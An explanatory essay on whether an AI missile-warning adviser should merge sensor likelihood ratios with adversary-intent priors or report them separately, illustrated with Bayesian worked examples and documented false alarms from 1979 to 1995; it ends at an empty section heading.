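# Sensor evidence and adversary intent in AI warning of rare catastrophic attacks: combine them or report them separately?

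## What would an AI warning adviser have to combine?

A nuclear-armed state's missile-warning system uses infrared satellites, radars and command posts to detect an attack in time to respond. These systems sometimes raise false alarms, and a real attack would leave leaders only minutes to react, so someone has to judge quickly whether an alarm is real. That judgement draws on what the instruments recorded and how likely the adversary was to attack in the first place. An AI system that advises on the alarm can combine the two into a single probability of attack, or report them separately and leave people to combine them.

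Whether to combine sensor evidence with adversary intent or report them separately is more than a question of layout, because the same alarm can mean a 1% or a 91% chance of attack, depending on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which no sensor measures. The same problem arises in warning of other rare catastrophic attacks, such as nuclear terrorism, but real alarms are best documented in missile warning.

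### What the sensors saw and what the adversary might do

Sensor evidence is what the instruments recorded and how strongly it favours "attack" over "no attack". For example, a satellite might register the heat of a rocket plume, or a radar might track an object on a ballistic path. Strategic plausibility is how likely an attack, or an attack of a particular form, seems given the adversary's aims, doctrine and situation. A Soviet duty officer relied on strategic plausibility in September 1983 when he disbelieved a satellite alarm partly because five missiles seemed too few for an American attack (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

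Sensor evidence and adversary intent are uncertain for different reasons. Engineers who know a detector's false-alarm rate exactly still cannot say whether it will misfire on a given day. The National Academies, in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), use this as an example of inherent randomness, which better testing can measure and a better detector can reduce. Uncertainty about an attacker's goals and motives comes from lack of knowledge. Intelligence work can reduce it, or increase it by revealing something nobody had considered. Sensor evidence can involve both kinds of uncertainty, since engineers may not know the false-alarm rate, and the National Academies hold that Bayesian probability can handle both. But different people supply the sensor and intent inputs, using different methods, and the errors in each have different causes.

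### The arithmetic

The rule for merging the two is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use here in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In the form that Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* gives:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior, or base rate, is the probability of attack before considering the present alarm. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed data are if there is an attack than if there is none. The posterior is the probability of attack after combining the prior with the evidence. (A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.) In the simplest version, sensor evidence enters through the likelihood ratio and strategic plausibility through the prior.

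A hypothetical detector alarms in 99% of attacks and in 1 of every 10,000 attack-free periods, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900. A period can be an hour or a day, provided the prior probability of attack refers to the same length of time.

Suppose relations are calm and the prior is one in a million. The prior odds are also about one in a million, the posterior odds are about 0.0099, and the probability of attack is about 1%. Now suppose there is a crisis and the prior is one in a thousand. The posterior odds are about 9.9, and the probability of attack is about 91%. Counting cases over a million periods makes it easier to see why:

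| In a million periods | Calm: prior of one in a million | Crisis: prior of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 1,000 |
| Alarms during attacks | about 1 | 990 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1% | about 91% |

The two columns differ only in the number of real attacks. The detector makes the same hundred or so mistakes in both, and the sensor evidence behind any single alarm is identical. People who hear that a detector catches 99% of attacks often treat its alarm as near-proof of an attack, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

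Radar engineers can make the same calculation. Cassady (2019), in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic*, supplements a radar's probabilities of detection and false alarm with a curve that shows the operator what share of detections are genuine at each setting. In one of his cases, with a fairly weak signal, a sensitive setting catches 80% of targets and gives a false alarm 35% of the time when there is no target. A stricter setting catches only 50% of targets but cuts false alarms to 8%. The likelihood ratio of a detection rises from about 2.3 to about 6.3, so the strength of an alarm as evidence depends partly on the threshold setting.

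At those settings, Cassady puts the share of genuine detections at 70% and 86%, but these figures depend on a prior of 50%, which he thinks is acceptable when the operator has no idea whether a target is present. That prior might be reasonable for aircraft in a busy sky. In the missile example, it would give a posterior of 99.99% for an alarm that is false about 99 times in 100 in calm times. Any system that outputs a posterior uses a prior, even if its designers only accepted a default.

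Each additional independent sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by a factor that depends on its reading. Suppose a second detector of the same quality, whose errors are independent, also alarms in the calm case. The odds rise by another factor of 9,900, and the probability of attack goes from 1% to about 99%. If the second detector does not alarm, the odds fall about a hundredfold, because such a detector misses only 1% of attacks. Even in the crisis case, the probability then drops from 91% to about 9%. These results depend on the detectors' errors being independent, and the National Academies warn that two apparently independent sources can share an unrecognised source of error. In the extreme case, where one fault would set off both detectors, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 1%.

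Both inputs are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. Operators can count false alarms on ordinary days, but nobody has observed a warning system during a real large-scale nuclear attack, so the 99% would have to come from test launches and simulation. The prior is even less certain, because there is no series of past nuclear attacks to calculate a frequency from. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the sensors that serve American nuclear forces, treats all these probabilities as degrees of belief and cautions that the evidence behind them may be too thin to make the figures precise. It would not be very surprising if two competent analysts disagreed about the prior by a factor of a thousand, which is the full difference between the two columns of the table.

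### How probable is probable enough?

Even when the posterior is perfectly accurate, a leader's best decision also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If F is the harm from acting on a false alarm and M is the additional harm from failing to act on a real attack, then acting has the lower expected harm when the probability of attack is greater than F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, this threshold is 50%.

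For most responses to a missile alarm, acting on a false alarm and failing to act on a real attack are far from equally bad, so the same alarm can justify one response and rule out another. Waking senior officials for nothing does little harm, while failing to wake them during an attack does a great deal. If the missed attack is 999 times worse, the threshold for waking them is 0.1%, and the 1% probability of attack after an alarm in the calm case is well above that. Launching nuclear missiles reverses the balance, because launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. If that is 99 times worse than failing to launch in time, the threshold is 99%, and even the 91% probability in the crisis case is too low. These ratios are also illustrative, and governments could reasonably disagree about them. For example, waiting would be worse for a state that expects to lose most of its weapons on the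 ground than for one with submarines hidden at sea.

There is usually a third option, which is to gather more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probability thresholds for doctors choosing whether to treat a suspected disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and run a test first in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. In missile warning, the further test might be to wait for a radar to confirm what a satellite detected, and its main drawback is the delay.

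Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, build time into a formal model of an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to alert a leader now or wait for another signal. The model keeps its ingredients apart:

- One component holds the adversary's intentions and capabilities.
- Another updates the probable state of the crisis as noisy signals come in.
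- A third projects how soon the crisis might turn into an attack.
- The last holds the costs: what an alert costs whether or not it is true, what a missed attack costs, and how much lead time each planned response needs.

In the model, an alert that arrives too late for the response counts as a failure, so waiting for certainty can itself cause a failure. Blum and Paté-Cornell also assume that the analyst and the leader share the same preferences. An AI adviser that gives a verdict ("attack" or "no attack") needs the same assumption, because its threshold for declaring an attack depends on somebody's judgment of how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed attack. An adviser that gives a probability leaves that judgment to the leader, though it still sets the prior.

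### Three kinds of report

Suppose the alarm in the running example sounds in calm times. The adviser could report it in three ways.

- A combined report gives only the posterior, or a verdict drawn from it: "The probability of attack is about 1%."
- A separate report gives the strength of the sensor evidence and the prior as distinct findings: "This alarm is 9,900 times more probable if there is an attack than if there is none. Before the alarm, the probability of an attack in this period was one in a million."
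- A layered report gives both of those findings and also shows what follows when they are combined: "Together they give about 1%. If the prior were one in a thousand, they would give about 91%."

A combined report is the shortest, and it saves a frightened person from doing the calculation, but it hides how the adviser reached the number. A reported chance of attack of about 50% could come from the detector above, with its likelihood ratio of 9,900, when the prior was one in 10,000. It could also come from a detector ten times as prone to false alarms, with a likelihood ratio of 990, when the prior was one in a thousand. An official who has just learned that the adversary's exercise ended yesterday needs to know which prior the adviser used and whether it already reflected that news. If the news is instead that a satellite is faulty, the official needs to know the likelihood ratio.

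Reporting sensor evidence and adversary intent separately shows what a warning is based on, but leaves people to do the multiplication that combines them. A layered report gives both the combined result and its parts, but it is longer, and people may not have time to read it.

### Detection, assessment and the decision to launch

Nuclear warning and response involve three jobs. Detection establishes that something is in flight. Assessment judges whether it is an attack and, if so, who launched it and what the target is. The launch decision determines whether to use nuclear weapons in reply. An adviser that combines sensor evidence with a prior is doing assessment.

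Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) give the best public description of the American nuclear warning system in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, though they had to infer much of it because so much of the system is secret. Satellites, radars and aircraft send data to central command posts. The system automatically generates an alert when the processed data cross preset thresholds, but only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, a requirement known as dual phenomenology. Senior officials at centres such as the National Military Command Center then check the alerts against further sources. Software already helps characterise the threat and lay out options. Only the president can authorise a nuclear launch.

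Saltini and colleagues use "strategic warning" for this whole process of detecting and assessing an attack. Intelligence analysts often use the term more narrowly, for signs that an adversary may be preparing to attack rather than detection of an attack under way. The narrower sense is more useful here because those signs are what should change the prior probability of an attack.

Public information suggests that AI is being used for detection first, with assessment close behind. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing early-warning systems are semi-automated and still rely on human operators to interpret incoming data. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Such software uses only sensor evidence. Agahi thinks AI may well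 be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

The Pentagon is also seeking software that would take in some of that context. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited bids for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would combine video, satellite imagery and radar with classified intelligence reports to produce "confidence-scored alerts" for analysts or automated workflows. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, relates the project to missile defence, where operators have to decide very fast how to use scarce interceptors. The Unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two.

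Nothing in the solicitation ties this software to nuclear launch decisions, but a single confidence score drawn from both radar tracks and intelligence reports is close to a combined report. The Defense Innovation Unit also asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which might let an analyst separate the score into its parts. It does not ask for the prior and the strength of the sensor evidence as separate figures.

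The evidence is thinner for nuclear systems themselves. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to modernising nuclear command and control, for processing data and supporting decisions, and that humans would still make the final decisions. Saltini and colleagues take this, along with partnerships between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories, as a sign that integration is very probably under way. The partnerships are weak evidence about warning, since they concern research and the testing of models. American command strategy is somewhat better evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the strategy as having three pillars: sense, make sense and act. AI belongs mainly to "make sense", and one of the strategy's priorities is to bring nuclear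 command and control into this framework.

AI could also affect the prior without being part of the warning system. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI used in ordinary intelligence analysis can affect how leaders interpret warnings and assess an adversary's intentions. An official might then receive an AI's reading of the sensors and an AI-influenced view of the adversary, and mistake them for independent assessments. Messmer notes that there is little data from nuclear crises to train such systems on, so a model trained on other kinds of crisis may misread the signals in a nuclear one.

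### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will stay in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of them and has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

States word their commitments to human control over nuclear weapons differently, and the differences matter for an AI adviser. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pakistan has said it supports human control over decisions to use them, and India's statement of February 2026 also concerns decisions about the weapons. These statements are all about the launch decision. The United States, Britain and France went further in a joint paper of August 2022, promising human control and involvement in "all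 actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, and the Trump administration repeated the part about informing in May 2026. Informing a decision presumably includes assessment. Russia said in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in the nuclear field, and China said in a white paper of November 2025 that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep all relevant weapons systems under their control.

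Some states might not keep such promises. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It is also unclear what the promises mean. The American military distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must authorise each engagement, from a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. The Arms Control Association finds no internationally agreed definitions, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on putting the principle into practice. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) likewise reports limited clarity about national positions and terms such as "meaningful human control".

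In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, a 2026 statement, the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". The running example gives one reason to agree. Suppose a machine reports a 91% chance of attack, an analyst glances at the figure and passes it up, and a president makes the decision personally. Even with humans involved at every stage, the president may not know that the 91% depends on a prior of one in a thousand, or who chose that prior.

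## What happened in documented missile-warning false alarms?

In the American warning system of the late 1970s, officers assessed each alarm by telephone. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, received data from every warning satellite and radar. It sent a running summary to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's summary with part of the data behind it.

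If something looked like a threat, the centres joined a conference call. The routine kind was a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders and could lead to airborne command posts taking off, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report between 43 and 255 display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. They know of no missile attack conference at any date.

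Other figures don't quite match these. *Report on Recent False Alerts* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the warning system, gives 1,500 to 2,000 display conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, with fewer than 100 a year about a possible threat to North America. The lower published range probably covers only these more serious conferences. The count of threat assessment conferences is less certain. William Odom, an army officer and military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described a threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978 as the third that year (*Daily Report Item*, 1978). Either the published counts are incomplete, or Odom counted more loosely.

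A computer error at a radar called PARCS caused the false alarm that day. Odom wrote that an attack had looked very unlikely from the beginning, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence. Real missiles would have passed other sensors first. This argument from plausibility is based on a missile's path and requires no judgment about Soviet intentions.

### One radar on the Oregon coast, October 1979

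At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast reported a submarine-launched missile with an impact point about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom listened to the warning call and described it to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). He heard NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

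Under the rules, the Pentagon duty officer should have opened a higher-level call, known as NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom does not mention anyone arguing about what the Soviet Union might want.

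A high-confidence report from PARCS did not establish that an attack was under way. A few weeks earlier, the radar had also reported a track with high confidence. It had correctly detected an object, but the object was a piece of space hardware falling out of orbit.

The evidence from the week of the Oregon alarm did not establish its cause. The usual explanation is another falling space object, which the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives in a caption to a picture of the radar station at Mount Hebo. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made this look less probable. The radar's software was supposed to distinguish falling objects from missiles, and investigators had found no sign of a malfunction. Odom thought the cause might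 never be known, though later investigators may have learned more.

### Test data on the live displays, November 1979

Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official account, written mostly by Harold Brown, the defense secretary. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed none of these launches and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. According to Brown, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute, and a threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes.

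Meanwhile, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert level.

Brown was reassuring a president, and the timing he gave may be too favorable. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive collection, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an "attack was underway". But NORAD briefers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start. These accounts cannot all be right, but they agree that when someone checked the sensor data, nothing in it matched the display.

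Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, thinks low tension between the superpowers encouraged scepticism about the alarm from the start. That is quite likely, but he names no officer who dismissed the alarm because an attack made no sense, and Brown credits the sensors. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan within weeks, and people seeing the same display after that would have been more anxious.

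The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the false alarm to a NORAD test of software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. This account corrects the best-known story, which Wright repeats, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one.

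### Real missiles on an uncertain course, March 1980

On the evening of 14 March 1980, sensors correctly detected two missiles that the Soviet Union had launched from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980) called the launches "not unusual" in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. But early in a flight, tracking data allow a wide range of possible landing points, and for one of these missiles the range, or "fan", included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

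SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later NORAD and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and the airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, when further tracking placed both impact points in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast.

The sensors gave strong evidence that a missile was in flight but weak evidence that it was heading for the United States, and a single statement of confidence would have obscured that difference. An attack seemed less plausible because the Soviet Union often tested missiles from that site. The duty officers convened the conference anyway, and Odom thought they might have avoided it but were prudent to go ahead. Better tracking settled the matter after five tense minutes.

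### A faulty chip, June 1980

On 28 May 1980, the displays at SAC and at the backup centre in Maryland showed incoming missiles for a few seconds, 2,020 at one site and 9,000 at the other, but nobody called a conference.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller had sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. SAC's display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly landed.

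According to a Defense Department fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after Carter had read it, the satellites and radars with direct lines to SAC and the Pentagon gave no indication of hostile missiles, and NORAD's own data showed none either. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD chronology, adds that different centres saw different numbers at different times. It lists a series of sensor checks but no argument about Soviet intentions.

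The officers were nonetheless slow to end it. NORAD assessed the data as false about a minute after the Pentagon opened a display conference. Nine minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, this was to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. It prompted the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which stayed up for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. A week later, Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that the June alarms had lasted about three minutes each.

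NORAD then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment conference. SAC still sent crews to their aircraft, although its officers had good reason to suspect the computer. An alarm from a machine that failed three days ago is weaker evidence than the same alarm from a machine with no recent failures, but SAC's procedures did not account for this difference.

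The immediate cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some zeros with twos. This explanation may be incomplete. A few days into the inquiry, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that nobody yet knew what had triggered the displays. In July, Brown reported that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again under test.

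In both November and June, the computers that merged and passed on the sensor data were at fault, and officers dismissed the alarm by checking the sensors directly. In November, a single fault made several command centres display the same attack, so they appeared to confirm each other (an example of common-cause failure). The June fault was easier to spot because the numbers did not match. Afterwards SAC changed its rules so that crews would not move on a display alone. The controller needed either a statement from NORAD of at least medium confidence in the system or data directly from a sensor. An AI adviser that merged everything into one figure would have the same role as NORAD's computer, and people could catch its mistakes in the same way only if they kept the direct sensor feeds.

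### When did Brzezinski's telephone ring?

The usual date for the most famous detail of these alarms, Odom's night-time calls to Brzezinski, may be wrong. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive gave that date in 2012. Kimball dates the calls to 3 June 1980.

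The alarm of 3 June fits better, because it happened in the middle of the night and a chip that inserts twos produces numbers such as 200, 220 and 2,020. In a note on that night's conference, which the Archive quotes in a headline, Odom wrote, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." Gates was writing years later from what Brzezinski had told him, and most likely joined the cause of one alarm to the story of another. The Oregon alarm also came before dawn, but that was evidently not the night of the call, because Odom told Brzezinski in a note on it that the White House switchboard could have put him and the president on the line instantly.

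### Petrov's reasons, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported the launch of an American missile from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and then of four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre south of Moscow that had to validate such warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) concluded in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, the missile field and the sun had probably lined up so that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same fields from an angle the reflection could not reach.

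Petrov reported a false alarm. People usually remember one of his reasons, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Chatham House, the London policy institute, lists others in a study based mainly on his interviews:

- No radar or telescope confirmed the launches.
- The computer gave the warning its highest grade of reliability, which struck Petrov as more than the system could achieve in those conditions. He had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and the satellites had gone into service in a hurry.
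- An American first strike would not consist of so few missiles from a single base. He also had a strong feeling that the United States would not attack in this way.

Only the last of these reasons concerns strategy. The argument from reliability is about the instrument. Petrov trusted the alarm less because its confidence score was very high, which is the opposite of how such scores are usually read.

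The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it may seem. Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, about fifteen minutes before impact, while the satellites were meant to give about thirty minutes' warning. The radars would therefore have shown nothing in the first minutes after a real launch. Petrov made his report before the lack of radar detections became informative, and he later put the odds at the time that the attack was real at 50/50.

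Chatham House also reports that he checked other satellites in the system and found that their readings matched. This is hard to explain if the false alarm came from a reflection that depended on one satellite's position, unless the readings came through the same software. No public source resolves this discrepancy.

Strategic plausibility pulled in two directions that night. Relations were dreadful: Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and the KGB had been collecting signs of an American first strike since 1981. That raised the probability of an attack in general. Petrov's argument was about the form an attack would take, and it lowered the probability of this attack in particular. (How much "only five missiles" really proves is a calculation for later.)

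Podvig disputes the popular account that Petrov personally averted a nuclear war. Petrov reported to the headquarters of the warning forces, which was below the command of the air defence forces and the General Staff. He remembered the General Staff telephoning him for information, so the alarm may have reached them automatically. Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. In his account, if commanders had believed the alarm, they could at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces to retaliate, and the missiles would have stayed in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. Chatham House likewise describes Soviet policy as launching under attack rather than on warning. Petrov's judgement was sound, and he made it without knowing how his superiors would react, but he was one of several checks against a mistaken launch.

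### A Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, picked it up. According to Chatham House, the rocket's radar signature resembled that of a Trident II, the missile carried by American submarines, and it flew higher than earlier Norwegian rockets.

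Two Russian satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and working correctly. They could show that no mass launch was under way from the United States, but they could provide little information on whether a submarine in northern waters had launched a single missile.

Relations with the United States were good, which should have made an attack very improbable. Yet Russian officials could explain a single missile as preparation for a larger strike, since a high-altitude nuclear burst could blind the radars with an electromagnetic pulse. Petrov had taken the small size of an apparent attack as a sign of error, but here an even smaller one looked like the possible start of a war. Both arguments are coherent, which is a good reason to be wary of plausibility arguments based on the size of an attack.

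The most useful piece of information was a letter. On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry had notified neighbouring countries, including Russia, that Norway would launch a research rocket between 15 January and 10 February. The Russian foreign ministry failed to pass the letter on to the military by some accounts, though another has it lost in the post. The letter was relevant to the probability of seeing such a radar track without an attack, although it was not a sensor reading and contained nothing about American aims. Anyone who had read it would have expected a large rocket to rise from Andøya that month, so the likelihood ratio of the radar track would have dropped close to 1.

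Chatham House cautions that it is unclear when President Boris Yeltsin became involved. In many retellings, he opened his nuclear briefcase within minutes, ready to order a strike. Chatham House reports another version, in which officials staged the activation of the briefcase the next day to display the readiness of the forces. Very few records of the Russian decisions are public, so it remains uncertain how the officers concluded that the rocket was harmless.

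### Two sources out of three

In the American cases, officers had a rule of thumb for when to believe an alarm. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, described it in 1993, in a passage quoted by Barrett and colleagues. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment.

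Strategic intelligence here means signs that the Soviet Union might be preparing to attack, so Blair's rule treats the prior probability of an attack as though it were a third sensor. This does no harm in calm times, because there are no such signs and both types of sensor have to agree. In a crisis, intelligence already counts as one of the two positive sources the rule requires, so a single false alarm from a satellite is enough to satisfy the rule.

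The hypothetical detectors from the running example show how misleading this can be. Suppose the satellite and the radar are two of those detectors, their errors are independent, and the priors are still one in a million in calm times and one in a thousand in a crisis.

| Situation | Satellite | Radar | Strategic intelligence | Result under Blair's rule | Probability of attack by Bayes' theorem |
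|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, one alarm | Attack | Nothing | Nothing | Not high confidence | about 0.01% |
| Calm, two alarms | Attack | Attack | Nothing | High confidence | about 99% |
| Crisis, one alarm | Attack | Nothing | Positive | High confidence | about 9% |

Under the rule, "high confidence" covers both a 99% and a 9% chance of attack. The rule counts positive indications and ignores the radar's silence, which ought to cut the odds a hundredfold. For a satellite alarm with a silent radar to reach 99%, the prior would have to be 50%, and intelligence would have to make an attack as likely as not before the alarm sounded. (If the missiles would still be below the radar's horizon, its silence means nothing, and the crisis figure is 91%.)

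A president who hears "high confidence" during a crisis is likely to take the alarm more seriously because of the crisis. That would count the tension twice, because it already supplied one of the two positive indications in the assessment.

Blair described a further relaxation in which NORAD was prepared, in a crisis, to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive indication, because it worried that saboteurs or jamming might knock one out just before an attack. The worry was reasonable, since an attacker would want to blind the defence. But under the two-of-three rule, tension plus a broken satellite link could amount to high confidence when no instrument had detected a missile. If sensors drop out through ordinary faults in 1% of periods, and an attacker would disable one in half of all attacks, the loss of a sensor has a likelihood ratio of 50, which would raise a prior probability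 of attack of one in a thousand to about 5%.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not test any of this, because none of them happened during a nuclear crisis. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers, or worse, if the same alarms had coincided with serious tension or Soviet missile tests. SAC's behaviour on 6 June 1980 suggests that officers follow a procedure even when they have reason to doubt the alarm. Blair used "in effect" to describe how the system worked in practice, and NORAD may never have written the rule down in that form.

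### Dual phenomenology since then

Dual phenomenology is stricter than Blair's rule because both of the sources that agree must be sensors, usually infrared satellites and radars, and intelligence cannot replace either. The fullest public text on how the United States applies it is a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained in redacted form in 2018. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction in detail and notes that later rules may have replaced it.

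The instruction rates warning coverage by the share of the threat area that the infrared and radar systems can each cover, with green for at least 75% and red for less than 25%. It defines strategic warning separately, as notice that hostilities may be imminent, probably from intelligence sources. Sensor evidence and intent therefore have different names and channels, although Hayes complains that "imminent" is defined loosely enough to mix warnings measured in minutes with those measured in days.

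Strategic warning of an attack on North America must be "unambiguous" as well as timely. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, commanders prefer speed and accept more false reports. The two systems share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in the common equipment could affect both. In peacetime, the instruction requires an operator in the overseas system to take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis or war the site commander may allow one. This change is much smaller than the one Blair described, because the two-action rule guards against accidental release and relaxing it does not change the standard of evidence.

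Russian practice also requires less confirmation in a crisis, according to a reconstruction by Barrett and colleagues from a book that Podvig edited. Normally a satellite detection alerts the command system and the radars confirm it. Once the forces are on high alert, the satellite signal may matter less, and the system can send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone. In that case the criteria for identifying a target may be somewhat stricter and the tracking time longer, which is sensible because a single source should meet a higher standard when no second source has to confirm it. Russian doctrine also lets Russia consider a first strike if an enemy attacks key parts of its warning or command system. Like NORAD's treatment of lost sensors, this makes it important to know whether a radar that stops reporting has been attacked or has broken down.

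China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require confirmation from both. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably doesn't require this. Chinese military researchers write a good deal about fusing data from many sensors into one verdict, often with machine learning. Some are optimistic that AI can tell real attacks from false alarms without slowing the response. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if a sensor fails. But once a model has merged the inputs, an officer may be unable to tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected the missile or whether one strong signal produced the verdict.

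This judgement about a secret system rests on open technical journals, and Richter and Tom admit that high confidence is impossible. Researchers publish far more readily on detection algorithms than on launch procedures, so a lack of articles about confirmation rules is weak evidence that no such rules exist. Evidence that would change Richter and Tom's minds includes separate assessments for each type of sensor, and signs that commanders treat the fused verdict as advice and check it against the individual sensors before reporting to the leadership.

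## When have expectations hidden or distorted real evidence?

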